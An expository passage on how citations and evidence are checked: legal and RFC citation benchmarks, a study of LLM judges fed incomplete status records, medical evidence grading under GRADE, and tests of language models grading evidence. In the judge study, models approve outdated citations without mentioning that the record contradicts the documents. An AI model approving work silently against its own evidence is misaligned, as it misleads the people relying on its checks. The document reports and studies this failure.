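Models are better at checking a citation than at supplying one. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models without search to name the authorities that American courts had cited in particular opinions. None scored above 7 out of 100, though the scoring was strict, because a suitable case that the court had not cited counted as wrong. On tasks where the models had to check a citation they were given, scores ranged from about 40 to 96. A model is therefore more likely to catch a real but wrong citation when asked to examine it than when asked to produce a better one.

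### The answer depends on the date

Neither of these studies distinguishes a repealed provision from one that was never relevant. Making that distinction requires a date, because a citation to a repealed statute, though wrong in advice about a contract signed today, may be right for one signed before the repeal.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai case in which a model's answer depended on which version of the law it was given. An insured woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. The legislature added them in 2015. A model given the 1999 text, which applied to the case, reached the same result as the Court, but the same model awarded the sister the money when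 given the current text of that section.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the law cited in 156,650 Thai decisions with the law as it stood in September 2026. At least one cited provision had since changed in 50.7 percent of all the decisions and in 67.1 percent of Supreme Court decisions. Many of the changes are harmless. When 13 models read the current text of an amended section instead of the text in force at the time, their scores fell by an average of 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Changes of wording did not lower the scores, while changes to the rule itself lowered them by 0.45. When the legislature had since repealed the section, scores fell by 0.79.

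A check of section numbers alone can't distinguish the old text from the new, since both have the same number. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that graded whether a model had used the right version.

### A status record with half its entries missing

An AI system can avoid some of these problems by consulting a status record. Commonly, a model judge receives a line from the record along with the answer and the relevant documents, and decides whether the citation is current. But such records are seldom complete. When a replacement is missing from the record (a record gap), the replaced document still appears to be in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether model judges notice the replacement anyway when the documents themselves point to it.

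Shah and colleagues used internet standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force develops and issues as numbered documents called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. A new version gets a new number, and the official index lists which RFC replaced which. The index separately lists updates, in which a newer RFC amends part of an older one but leaves it in force. The researchers drew 48 replacements from the index, all simple cases in which a single current RFC had replaced the old one.

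RFC 6312, for example, covers mobile networks and IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. It came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title. The judge sees a question such as "As of 2026-10-01, which document specifies 'Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment'?" and an answer that cites one document. Each replacement produces three such items, and Shah and colleagues matched it with a fourth item from a different pair of RFCs.

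| Item | What the answer cites | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 6312, for a date after its replacement | No |
| Control | RFC 6342, for the same date | Yes |
| Date control | RFC 6312, for a date before RFC 6342 existed | Yes |
| Decoy | The older RFC of another pair, which a newer RFC updates without replacing | Yes |

The date control shows whether a judge rejects old documents regardless of the date. In a pilot run, the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as much stronger models. But it also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was hardly using the date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to five. The decoy shows whether a judge rejects any document when there is a newer one on the same subject.

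The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Shah and colleagues had removed every sentence that stated the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. In most conditions the prompt also included a line headed "amendment record lookup", which gave the cited document's status on the date in question. Shah and colleagues created the gaps by randomly deleting 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, and for those the line read "in force".

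A judge got credit for catching a fault only if it named the cited RFC and objected that a later document had replaced it. A judge that rejected the answer for misstating the content got no credit. This rule mattered most for the controls, which were correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 26B each objected to around two fifths of the controls when they had only the texts, but never because the document was out of date. If any objection had counted, all three would have seemed bad at judging whether a document was current.

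Shah and colleagues also ran a simple lookup program that flags whatever the record lists as replaced. It catches all 48 faults with the complete record and 24 with the damaged one. It catches none of the gaps, so a judge that catches any of them must be using the documents.

### What the judges did at the gaps

With the complete record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. The lookup does the same without a language model, so a developer who tests a judge only with a good record learns very little about the judge.

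The table shows the 24 gaps. Each cell gives the number of the 24 outdated citations that the judge caught, followed in parentheses by the number of the 48 decoys it wrongly rejected as outdated.

| What the judge received besides the texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 (6) | 23 (8) | 17 (9) | 13 (6) |
| Record line: "in force" | 1 (0) | 9 (0) | 9 (4) | 0 (0) |
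| Record line: "no replacement recorded" | 6 (0) | 10 (0) | 11 (5) | 0 (0) |
| "In force", headed as an unverified note | 18 (4) | 24 (10) | 17 (9) | 2 (1) |
| "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 (6) | 23 (8) | 17 (7) | 5 (1) |

Adding the line "in force" to the record cut the number of replacements caught by Gemini from 23 to one, by GPT-5.5 from 23 to nine, by Claude from 17 to nine, and by Gemma from 13 to none. No judge caught any replacement that it had missed without the line. The documents were the same in both conditions, so the judges could infer most of these replacements but stopped reporting them when the record contradicted them.

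In all of the misses by Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and in 13 of Claude's 15, the model approved the answer without raising any problem. Those replies gave a reader no hint that the record and the documents disagreed.

Two of the gaps could be filled from a title with almost no inference. The prompt included the title of RFC 7142, "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic", but Gemini still approved a citation to RFC 1142 when the record line read "in force". It did the same with another pair whose title revealed the answer.

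Chance is not a good explanation for these losses, even though the numbers are small. Claude had the smallest loss, losing eight catches and gaining none. If a change were equally likely in either direction, the probability that all eight would go the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. Shah and colleagues also deleted a second random set of 24 links, half of which were in the first set too. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to four, GPT-5.5's from 24 to ten, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to none.

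The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. In the pilot, which used different gaps, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts. A dozen links can make a judge look resistant or easily misled, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the four judges.

One objection is that the judges had no suitable way to report a conflict, because the prompt's list of reasons included "superseded" and "content error" but nothing for a record that disagrees with the evidence. When Shah and colleagues later added such a reason, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 gaps, so the missing option partly explained that model's approvals. GPT-5.5 chose it twice, Gemma three times and Claude never, though Claude's ordinary catches rose from nine to 13. Every judge still caught fewer outdated citations than it had from the texts alone.

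The judges had reason to trust the record. The prompt presented it as an official lookup and gave no sign that anything was missing. The record was also correct about every decoy, and following it eliminated false alarms on decoys for three of the judges and more than halved Claude's.

### What a label or a warning changed

Shah and colleagues tested whether the judges missed gaps because the "in force" line is false there. They changed the line to "no replacement recorded", which is true, and it made little difference. Gemini rose from one catch to six, GPT-5.5 gained one, Claude gained two, and Gemma stayed at zero. With only 24 items, a small benefit could be real, but no judge came near the score it got from the texts alone.

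Presenting the record as less reliable worked much better for three of the models. When the same "in force" line appeared under the heading "unverified note from an automated tagger", GPT-5.5 caught all 24 and Gemini caught 18. When the line kept its official heading but came with a warning that the record omits some replacements, GPT-5.5 caught 23 and Gemini caught 22. Claude returned to 17 in both conditions. Its recovery is not statistically significant after correction for the twelve comparisons in this part of the study, but it had only eight lost catches to recover. Gemma recovered at most five.

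These results make it less likely that the original drop occurred because the line was short, explicit and close to the end of the prompt, while the replacement had to be pieced together from two abstracts. The label and the warning left the line just as short and in the same place. The results fit better with the idea that the judges relied on the record because it looked official. Shah and colleagues claim no more than that, since they tried only one version of each wording.

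The warning brought back the false alarms along with the catches. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected eight decoys and Gemini six, the same numbers as with no record. Shah and colleagues conclude that these judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other. They reason that the record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed the evidence would have had no reason to reject more of them.

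The false alarms show that titles and abstracts do not fully separate replacements from updates, but they are weak evidence about how the judges combined the two sources. The judge cannot know that the record is right about a decoy, because a decoy and a gap look much the same in the prompt. Both have an older document, a newer one on the same subject, and a line reading "in force". Once a warning has made that line less reliable, even a careful reader should give it less weight in both cases.

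Whether a warning is worth adding depends on how much is missing from the record. In this experiment half of the 48 replacements were missing, and with the warning GPT-5.5 caught 14 more outdated citations but raised eight more false alarms. If only 5 percent of the replacements had been missing, which is two or three, the warning would have helped it catch one or two more outdated citations, and it would still have raised about eight more false alarms.

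### How far the result carries

The judges seem to have recognized many replacements because the old and new documents resembled each other. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new RFCs have nearly identical titles, and each judge caught 29 to 33 of those faults from the texts alone. In the other 15 pairs, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude seven and Gemma two. Every decoy that a judge rejected in that condition also had a title nearly identical to its newer neighbor's.

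Abstracts may have helped too. A replacement with the same title usually repeats most of the old abstract, while an update with the same title rarely does. Shah and colleagues noticed this only after the runs and had not matched the decoys for it, so their results cannot separate the title's influence from the abstract's. Some of the false alarms are debatable. All four judges rejected RFC 6810, which RFC 8210 updates with a new version of the same protocol. The index lists RFC 6810 as in force, but an engineer asking which document specifies the protocol might well want the newer one.

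Resemblance between documents is a reasonable clue for internet standards but will be a much worse one elsewhere. An amendment to a contract can be a single page that looks nothing like the contract. A decision that overrules another normally has different parties, different facts and a different name. If a model judging such texts catches fewer outdated citations to begin with, it has fewer correct catches to lose when the record is wrong, but it also offers less protection when the record has a gap.

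The test is narrow in other ways. It covers one collection of documents, and the judges read abstracts, not full texts. Every fault involves a document that was replaced entirely, but *Mulhall* lost its force on only one point, and statutes often change one section at a time. The gaps were random, whereas a real record is more likely to lack the most recent amendments or everything from one careless issuer. Four judges, mostly run once per prompt, cannot show how language models in general behave.

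Shah and colleagues first tried the experiment on real rooftop solar regulations from eight Indian jurisdictions. No official list of amendments existed, so they had an AI system extract one from 111 documents. Human reviewers then disagreed with the AI-built answer key on 18 of 60 candidate cases, and the team presented the study as descriptive only. The study still shows the kinds of errors and gaps an improvised status record can contain. In a sample of 34 of the record's 186 links, five recorded a change that had not taken place. The record included the replacements for 11 of the 14 replaced clauses in the final test cases.

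### "In force" and "no replacement recorded"

To conclude from the entry "no replacement recorded" that a document is in force, a reader has to know how complete the record is. That entry describes the record rather than the document, and it stays true even if the record has missed replacements.

The formula for unflagged cases in a citator also applies here. Shah's faults and decoys together cite 96 older documents. Half of these had been replaced, and the damaged record was missing half of those replacements. It therefore showed 72 documents as in force, correctly for the 48 cited by the decoys and wrongly for the 24 whose replacements were missing. A third of its "in force" lines for these documents were wrong, all because of the gaps.

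The organization that publishes the RFC standards also keeps the complete index of replacements, so if the index shows no replacement for an RFC, there almost certainly is none. But someone compiled the solar record afterwards from whatever documents were at hand, and nobody has counted what is missing. If it shows no replacement for a clause, the clause may be current, or the list may be missing an amendment.

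A status line should therefore say "in force" only if someone has established that. Otherwise, it should give the date and coverage of the search that found no replacement. The four judges mostly treated "no replacement recorded" as if it meant "in force", so the more accurate wording alone helped little.

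## How medicine grades evidence

A status record can show that a study has not been retracted, but not how strong its evidence is. In medicine, the second question is often harder, because dozens of studies of one drug may disagree even though none has been retracted. Reviewers first addressed it with evidence hierarchies, which rank study designs by how trustworthy their results usually are. Many now use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which starts with a simple ranking and then adjusts it.

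### Why the design of a study matters

Several studies found that the risk of pancreatic cancer rose with the amount of coffee people drank. The link was due to smoking, not coffee, because smoking causes pancreatic cancer and smokers drank more coffee than other people, with the heaviest smokers drinking the most. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, use the case to warn about confounding, in which some other difference between the groups produces the apparent effect. Researchers can adjust for smoking if they have recorded it accurately, but not for a difference that nobody measured. A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, so both groups tend to have similar numbers of smokers and of people with any unrecorded trait.

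A trial's results can also mislead by chance. Suppose 50 patients get a useless drug, another 50 get nothing, and each patient has a 10 percent risk of dying. The groups will differ by four or more deaths about a quarter of the time. Reviewers reduce this problem with a meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of the results of similar trials.

Pooling trials doesn't help if the disappointing ones are missing. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published as positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 successes and three failures, while the FDA had seen roughly as many failures as successes.

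### From the annual checkup to GRADE

The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination had to decide what belonged in a routine checkup, and in 1979 it published one of the first formal rankings of medical evidence. The top level required at least one properly randomized trial. Below that came well-designed cohort studies, which follow treated and untreated people over time, and case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't. Comparisons between times or places ranked lower, along with dramatic results such as those of penicillin in the 1940s, and expert opinion ranked last.

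Later authors drew such rankings as a pyramid, often topped by systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. A pyramid is easy to teach, but it ranks papers by type alone, so a small, badly run trial ranks above a large, careful cohort study, and a review of poor trials ranks above both.

Organizations also drew up their own rankings. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed more than 100 sources on such systems and selected 19 systems for rating single studies and seven for grading a body of evidence. Readers of guidelines had trouble working out what a grade meant. The GRADE Working Group, an international group of methodologists, set out a common system in *Grading quality of evidence and strength of recommendations*, published in the *BMJ* in June 2004. The World Health Organization, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence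 and Cochrane, a large publisher of systematic reviews, have adopted the system.

Over the next twenty years the guidance spread across so many papers that users struggled to find the current version. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) gives this as a reason for Core GRADE, a seven-part restatement of the essentials that appeared in the *BMJ* that year.

### One outcome at a time

A GRADE rating applies to all the evidence about a treatment's effect on one outcome, such as deaths within a year. The same trial may be reliable for one outcome and unreliable for another. Knowing who got the drug can bias assessors' judgment of patients' pain but has little effect on their count of deaths. Patients also drop out of long surveys about quality of life, while researchers can usually still find out whether they are alive. Other reasons for doubt apply to the studies as a group, such as conflicting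 results or missing trials.

The collection may contain only one study. *Core GRADE*, a Q&A page from Clarity Research, includes a question from a reviewer whose team did not want to grade a single trial with very few events. Gordon Guyatt, who led the development of GRADE, replied that people considering the treatment need to know how certain the evidence is, however many studies there are. He thought the certainty in this case was clearly low and quite possibly very low.

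### How reviewers reach a grade

Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low, because of possible confounding. Harms that only treated people can suffer are an exception. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, which found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. Perforations hardly ever occur without the procedure, so the study provides high-certainty evidence even though it has no comparison group.

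Reviewers then consider five reasons to rate the evidence down.

The first is risk of bias. Reviewers check whether each trial hid upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients, whether patients and staff knew who got which treatment, and how many patients dropped out. They class each trial as low or high risk. Core GRADE suggests rating down when high-risk trials carry most of the weight in the meta-analysis, with 55 or 65 percent as possible cutoffs. When low-risk trials carry substantial weight and their results differ from those of the high-risk trials, reviewers use only the low-risk trials. In nine trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, treated patients left hospital one day sooner in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days sooner in the high-risk trials. The reviewers reported one day and did not rate down.

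Inconsistency means that the trials' results differ by more than chance would explain. A common measure is *I*², the percentage of the variation between results that comes from real differences between the studies. *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) generally treated values above 50 percent as inconsistent and below 20 percent as consistent. Indirectness means that the patients, treatments or outcomes in the trials differ somewhat from the ones in question, as when a trial measures blood pressure but the reader wants to know about strokes.

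Reviewers judge imprecision from the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tell reviewers to choose a threshold and check whether the interval crosses it. The threshold can be no effect or the minimal important difference, the smallest change patients would consider important. Reviewers lower the evidence rating by one level if the interval crosses the threshold, and usually by two if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

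The last reason is publication bias. Reviewers can seldom prove it, but they should suspect it when all the trials are small and companies paid for most of them. One review of flavonoids for hemorrhoids reported large benefits from 11 industry-sponsored trials, the largest of which had 234 patients.

Evidence from non-randomized studies can also go up. Meader, King and colleagues (2014), in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, list the three traditional reasons:

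- **A large effect.** Core GRADE suggests considering one level up if the treatment more than doubles or more than halves the risk, and two if it changes the risk more than fivefold.
- **A dose-response gradient.** Larger doses produce larger effects. The coffee studies had such a gradient too, so reviewers should not rate up if they suspect a similar explanation.
- **Confounding that works against the result.** If doctors gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients and those patients still did better, the real benefit is probably larger than it looks.

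Core GRADE keeps only the first two. It illustrates a large effect with sudden infant death syndrome, where observational studies found 4.46 times the odds of death among babies who slept on their fronts. No trial had randomized babies to different sleeping positions, but an association that strong justifies raising the evidence's rating by one level.

The result is one of four grades, each with a standard wording.

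| Certainty | How reviewers word a benefit |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether the treatment has a benefit |

Some reviewers reduce the procedure to a count of satisfied domains. *Pulmonary Telerehabilitation in COPD Patients*, a review of remote rehabilitation for lung disease, defines high certainty as satisfying all five domains, moderate as four, low as three and very low as two. This method omits the starting level and cannot lower the rating by two levels for a single problem, however serious. The review also defines high certainty as meaning that no further research can change confidence in the estimate, but further research could change confidence in an estimate with any grade.

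Rating the certainty of evidence and recommending a treatment are separate steps. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) says that guideline panels should recommend a treatment strongly when its advantages clearly outweigh its disadvantages, and conditionally when the balance is less clear. Panels weigh benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value. Strong recommendations generally need high or moderate certainty, but high certainty alone is not enough. A panel may be sure that a drug prevents a few minor infections and still recommend it only conditionally, because many patients would rather not take a pill every day.

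### A worked example

Suppose that randomized trials compare a new drug with usual care, and that 100 of every 1,000 patients on usual care return to hospital within a year. The meta-analysis gives a relative risk of 0.80, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.07. The formula for the change in events is

change per 1,000 = baseline risk per 1,000 × (relative risk − 1).

The best estimate is 100 × (0.80 − 1) = −20, or 20 fewer returns to hospital per 1,000 patients. The interval runs from 40 fewer to 7 more.

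The evidence starts at high. The reviewers decide that patients would care about a difference of 10 per 1,000. The estimate of 20 is larger than that, so they rate their certainty that the drug has an important benefit. They take off one level for imprecision because the interval extends past 10 fewer to no effect and slight harm. They take off another because trials with 70 percent of the weight did not blind the doctors who decided whether to readmit a patient, which may have exaggerated the benefit. The final grade is low, so the reviewers write in the summary that the drug *may* have an important benefit.

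Another rater could reasonably disagree on two points. If patients would care about a difference of only 5 per 1,000, 7 more returns to hospital is an important harm, and the rater would lower the rating two levels for imprecision. A rater might also call a trial high risk only if it fails on two or more items, and these trials fail on one. Guyatt and colleagues found published reviews that required one, two or three failures, and they consider a threshold of either one or two reasonable.

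| Smallest important difference | One failure makes a trial high risk | Two failures make a trial high risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per 1,000 | Low | Moderate |
| 5 per 1,000 | Very low | Low |

The four ratings come from the same trials and calculations. A smaller threshold does not always lower the grade. In another analysis of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. The evidence loses a level for imprecision if the threshold is 10, but not if it is 5.

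The grade also depends on how likely the patients are to return to hospital without the drug. If only 10 in 1,000 would return, the same relative risk gives 2 fewer returns per 1,000, with a range from 4 fewer to 0.7 more. Every effect in that range is smaller than either threshold. The reviewers would then be rating a different claim, that the drug makes little or no difference, and would not rate it down for imprecision.

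The rules leave much to judgment, as Guyatt's answer to a similar question shows. The question concerned two large trials with a relative risk of 0.88 and an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. He said that with no effect as the threshold, the evidence must lose at least one level, and that whether it loses a second is "a matter of intuitive judgment." He leaned toward taking off two levels. But if the reviewers had already rated down for another reason and felt that "low" described the evidence better than "very low", he said they should take off only one more. Guyatt holds that a grade should reflect the raters' considered overall impression. The rules therefore serve partly to explain a judgment that raters also reach by looking at the evidence as a whole.

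### Whether two raters agree

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports a study in which 15 members of the GRADE working group and 10 students of research methods rated the evidence for 16 outcomes. After two training exercises, they recorded an overall impression and then applied GRADE. With GRADE, reliability between two raters rose from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members and from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

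That is a large improvement, though the study's design probably exaggerates it a little. Each person gave the impression first and the GRADE rating second, so some of the gain may come from looking at the evidence for longer. Several of the researchers, including Guyatt, also helped develop GRADE.

Hartling and colleagues got much worse results when they applied GRADE to three of their own reviews. Two experienced reviewers independently rated each one, for 111 assessments in all. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the matches that would occur by luck:

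κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the overall grade, kappa was 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis, an infection of infants' lungs, and 0.18 in a review of pain relief after hip fractures. In the third review, on torn shoulder tendons, one rater gave every outcome the same overall grade, which makes kappa impossible to calculate. The two raters agreed 58 percent of the time.

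Raters agreed least about precision, with kappas of about 0.2 in all three reviews. They struggled to set a threshold for an important effect, and many outcomes had no meta-analysis, so there was no single confidence interval to check. They also disagreed about how far a grade could fall, with some thinking that any evidence deserved at least "low".

A larger test of a closely related American system also found poor agreement. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach to Grading the Strength*, gave 22 reviewers the same 10 exercises, based on published reviews of drugs for depression and rheumatoid arthritis. The reviewers agreed only slightly on the overall grade, and generally less than on the separate domains. A journal version, *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues,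 2013), concludes that the instructions may be good enough for trials that reviewers can pool, but that reviewers agree less when they have to rely on their own qualitative judgment.

This probably explains much of the gap between the studies. Mustafa's raters had training and worked with statistically pooled evidence, while Hartling's often had neither a pooled result nor an agreed threshold.

A study by Meader and colleagues helps show where reviewers disagree. They broke GRADE into 30 smaller questions, which pairs of reviewers answered for 29 meta-analyses. Agreement was perfect (a kappa of 1) on whether the confidence interval included both benefit and harm, and on the size of *I*². It was below chance on whether the patients and treatments in the trials matched those in the question. Kappa can be low when nearly every answer is "yes", even if reviewers mostly agree, so the last result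 may exaggerate the problem. Still, the study suggests that reviewers can agree on what the page contains but differ on how much it matters, much as the citators' editors found the same later decision but often gave it different labels.

### What trials leave out

Critics say evidence hierarchies overrate randomized trials. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that a trial shows a treatment worked for the people in it, and that concluding it will work elsewhere requires other knowledge. Hartling and colleagues object to how the hierarchies handle everything ranked below trials, because a cohort study that follows patients forward and adjusts for known confounders starts at the same level as a simple before-and-after comparison.

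A related complaint is that hierarchies neglect mechanism, or how a treatment works in the body. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a cause normally takes evidence both that the outcome varies with the treatment and that some mechanism connects them.

GRADE's defenders can reply that a study's design sets only the starting rating, since evidence from randomized trials can be downgraded to very low and observational evidence can be upgraded to high. Under Core GRADE, some treatments also need no trial. One example is insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, because nearly every patient did badly before insulin existed and patients have done far better since.

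The reply answers the first complaint better than the second. Mechanism is not among the reasons for rating evidence up. It comes in only indirectly, for example when reviewers decide whether results from one group of patients apply to another. Guyatt tells reviewers to drop a suspicion that a treatment works better in some patients unless they have a compelling biological reason for it.

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats, expecting to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial confirmed that the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomized 1,498 patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs killed people even though they suppressed the extra beats. A GRADE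 reviewer would have rated the earlier evidence down for indirectness, because it was about heartbeats and the question was about deaths.

### Whether high grades hold up

Under an older definition, a high grade meant that further research was unlikely to change the estimate. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested this prediction in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low* (2016). They took outcomes that Cochrane reviews had graded as high and prepared 160 documents representing the evidence at different levels of quality. Professional reviewers graded these with the American version of GRADE, without relying on the final answer. The researchers then checked whether each estimate matched the one from the full, high-quality evidence.

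The grades were poor predictors of which estimates would hold up. High-grade estimates held up less often than users of such reviews expected, and low-grade estimates held up more often than expected. Gartlehner's team also calculated how often someone using the grades would choose correctly between an estimate that had held up and one that had not. They would be right 56 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the definition, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

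An important limit of the study is that it included only outcomes that eventually reached a high grade. It left out questions that were never tested in good trials, where weak early results may be more misleading. It also tested whether estimates stayed the same, while Core GRADE now defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. An estimate can shrink from 40 fewer deaths to 20 fewer without crossing a threshold of 10. Still, the result is a reason not to read "high" and "low" as measured probabilities. *High quality of the evidence for medical and other health-related interventions* (2016) also found that high grades are scarce in Cochrane reviews, so there are few to test.

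A more visible kind of failure is a medical reversal, in which a better study shows that an established practice does not work or does harm. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. The results contradicted the practice in 146 articles (40%), supported it in 138 and were inconclusive in the rest. The share of all medical practice that is wrong is probably smaller than 40%, because researchers tend to test practices they have reason to doubt.

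The evidence in the case of the extra heartbeats was weak, but a randomized trial supported tight control of blood sugar in intensive care. In 2001, doctors in Leuven, Belgium, reported on 1,548 surgical patients. Of the 765 who received enough insulin to keep their blood sugar close to normal, 35 died in intensive care, compared with 63 of the 783 who received ordinary treatment. Hospitals in many countries took up the practice, and guidelines recommended it. In 2009, the NICE-SUGAR trial of 6,104 patients found the opposite. Within 90 days, 27.5 percent of the patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9 percent of the others.

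By today's rules, a reviewer would have lowered the grade of the Leuven result from high to moderate or below. The trial found a 43 percent reduction in deaths, and under Core GRADE, reviewers should distrust reductions of more than 40 percent unless the trials are large enough. Trials are large enough if they include at least as many patients as a new trial would need to detect a modest effect. Detecting a 25 percent reduction from a death rate of 8 percent would take about 5,100 patients, more than three times the number in the Leuven trial.

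Even so, a "moderate" grade would have meant that tight control likely saved lives, and for most intensive care patients it did not. That does not make the grade a mistake, because reviewers would be grading too harshly if every claim they graded moderate turned out to be true. The later trial also does not prove that the earlier one was wrong about its own patients. Most of them were recovering from heart surgery, and they received far more intravenous sugar than patients elsewhere, so insulin may have helped them.

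## What language models do with evidence grades and retractions

Doctors and patients now ask language models about the research on a treatment. A good answer has to convey how strong the evidence is, and it must not rely on a paper that has been retracted or does not exist.

### Grades in the model and grades in the answer

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether models internally represent the strength of evidence and whether they report it when asked. A program collected 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources. The sources rated the evidence for 20,611 of these claims, and Tayebi Arasteh converted the ratings to four levels, from high to very low. The study then compared the grades that 22 open-weight models gave when prompted with the grades that a linear probe read from the models' internal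 representations.

As a model processes a sentence, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a separate, much simpler program that scores each grade by multiplying these numbers by weights and adding up the results. Tayebi Arasteh set the weights using claims with known grades, without changing the model, and then tested the probe on 3,093 other claims.

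The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC for "low" is the chance, in percent, that the probe gives a higher score for "low" to a randomly chosen claim graded "low" than to a randomly chosen claim with a different grade. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect probe gives 100. The average over the four grades was 71.8 for the median model, and the probe picked the exact grade for 47 percent of the claims.

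The grades the models stated were much worse. The median model got 22.2 percent right, or 21.8 percent with eight worked examples in the prompt, while random guessing among four grades would get 25 percent. The stated grades had almost no correlation with the correct ones. These figures exclude models whose answers were unusable, which were six models when the prompt had no examples and seven when it did.

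Tayebi Arasteh's controls count against the idea that the models understand evidence but fail to mention it. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim, with no language model, reached an AUROC of 78.9, and adding the activations made the result worse for every model. The probe also worked best on the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and tended to do worse on larger ones, which would be odd if it were detecting an understanding of medicine.

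The probe also failed on unfamiliar sources. A probe trained on claims from two of the three grading systems scored 52.0 on the third, about the same as one trained on shuffled grades. The median score on unfamiliar clinical topics was 58.0, but individual topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The high scores came from topics whose claims all had one source, which the probe could recognize by its style. It had mostly learned which phrases go with which grade in this collection.

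The low scores for stated grades are also hard to interpret, because the answer key is a poor stand-in for GRADE. About 96 percent of the graded claims are findings of single trials from the Trialstreamer database. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by an automatic risk-of-bias score and called the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. A model that rated the evidence for a well-established drug as high would be marked wrong if the sentence came from a badly run trial, even though no reader could tell from one sentence about a result how well the trial was run.

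Always answering "low" would have scored 48.5 percent, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were "low". The probe's 47 percent is therefore less impressive than it looks next to 25 percent. The AUROC is the better figure because always giving the same answer would not raise it.

Tayebi Arasteh ran the experiments in June 2026, but on models released between 2023 and 2025, none with more than 70 billion parameters. The results are a good reason not to rely on the grades these models state, but they provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

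### Matching a systematic review

Other researchers have checked models' answers against Cochrane reviews, which is closer to what a doctor needs. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 reviews and asked 284 questions about the reviewers' conclusions. One question was whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than drugs do. The possible answers were higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data.

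The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4 percent right, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4 percent. Models did worst when the reviewers had found the effect uncertain, because they tended to choose a more definite answer. They also did worse when the reviewers had graded the evidence lower. Prompting them to summarize each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove the problem.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92 percent of the time when every study, read alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, and 41 percent of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models are not skeptical enough of their sources. The gap could also come from misreading. DeepSeek V3 itself decided what each study showed, so a study it misread counted as disagreeing with the reviewers, and the same misreading could then lead it to answer the full question wrongly.

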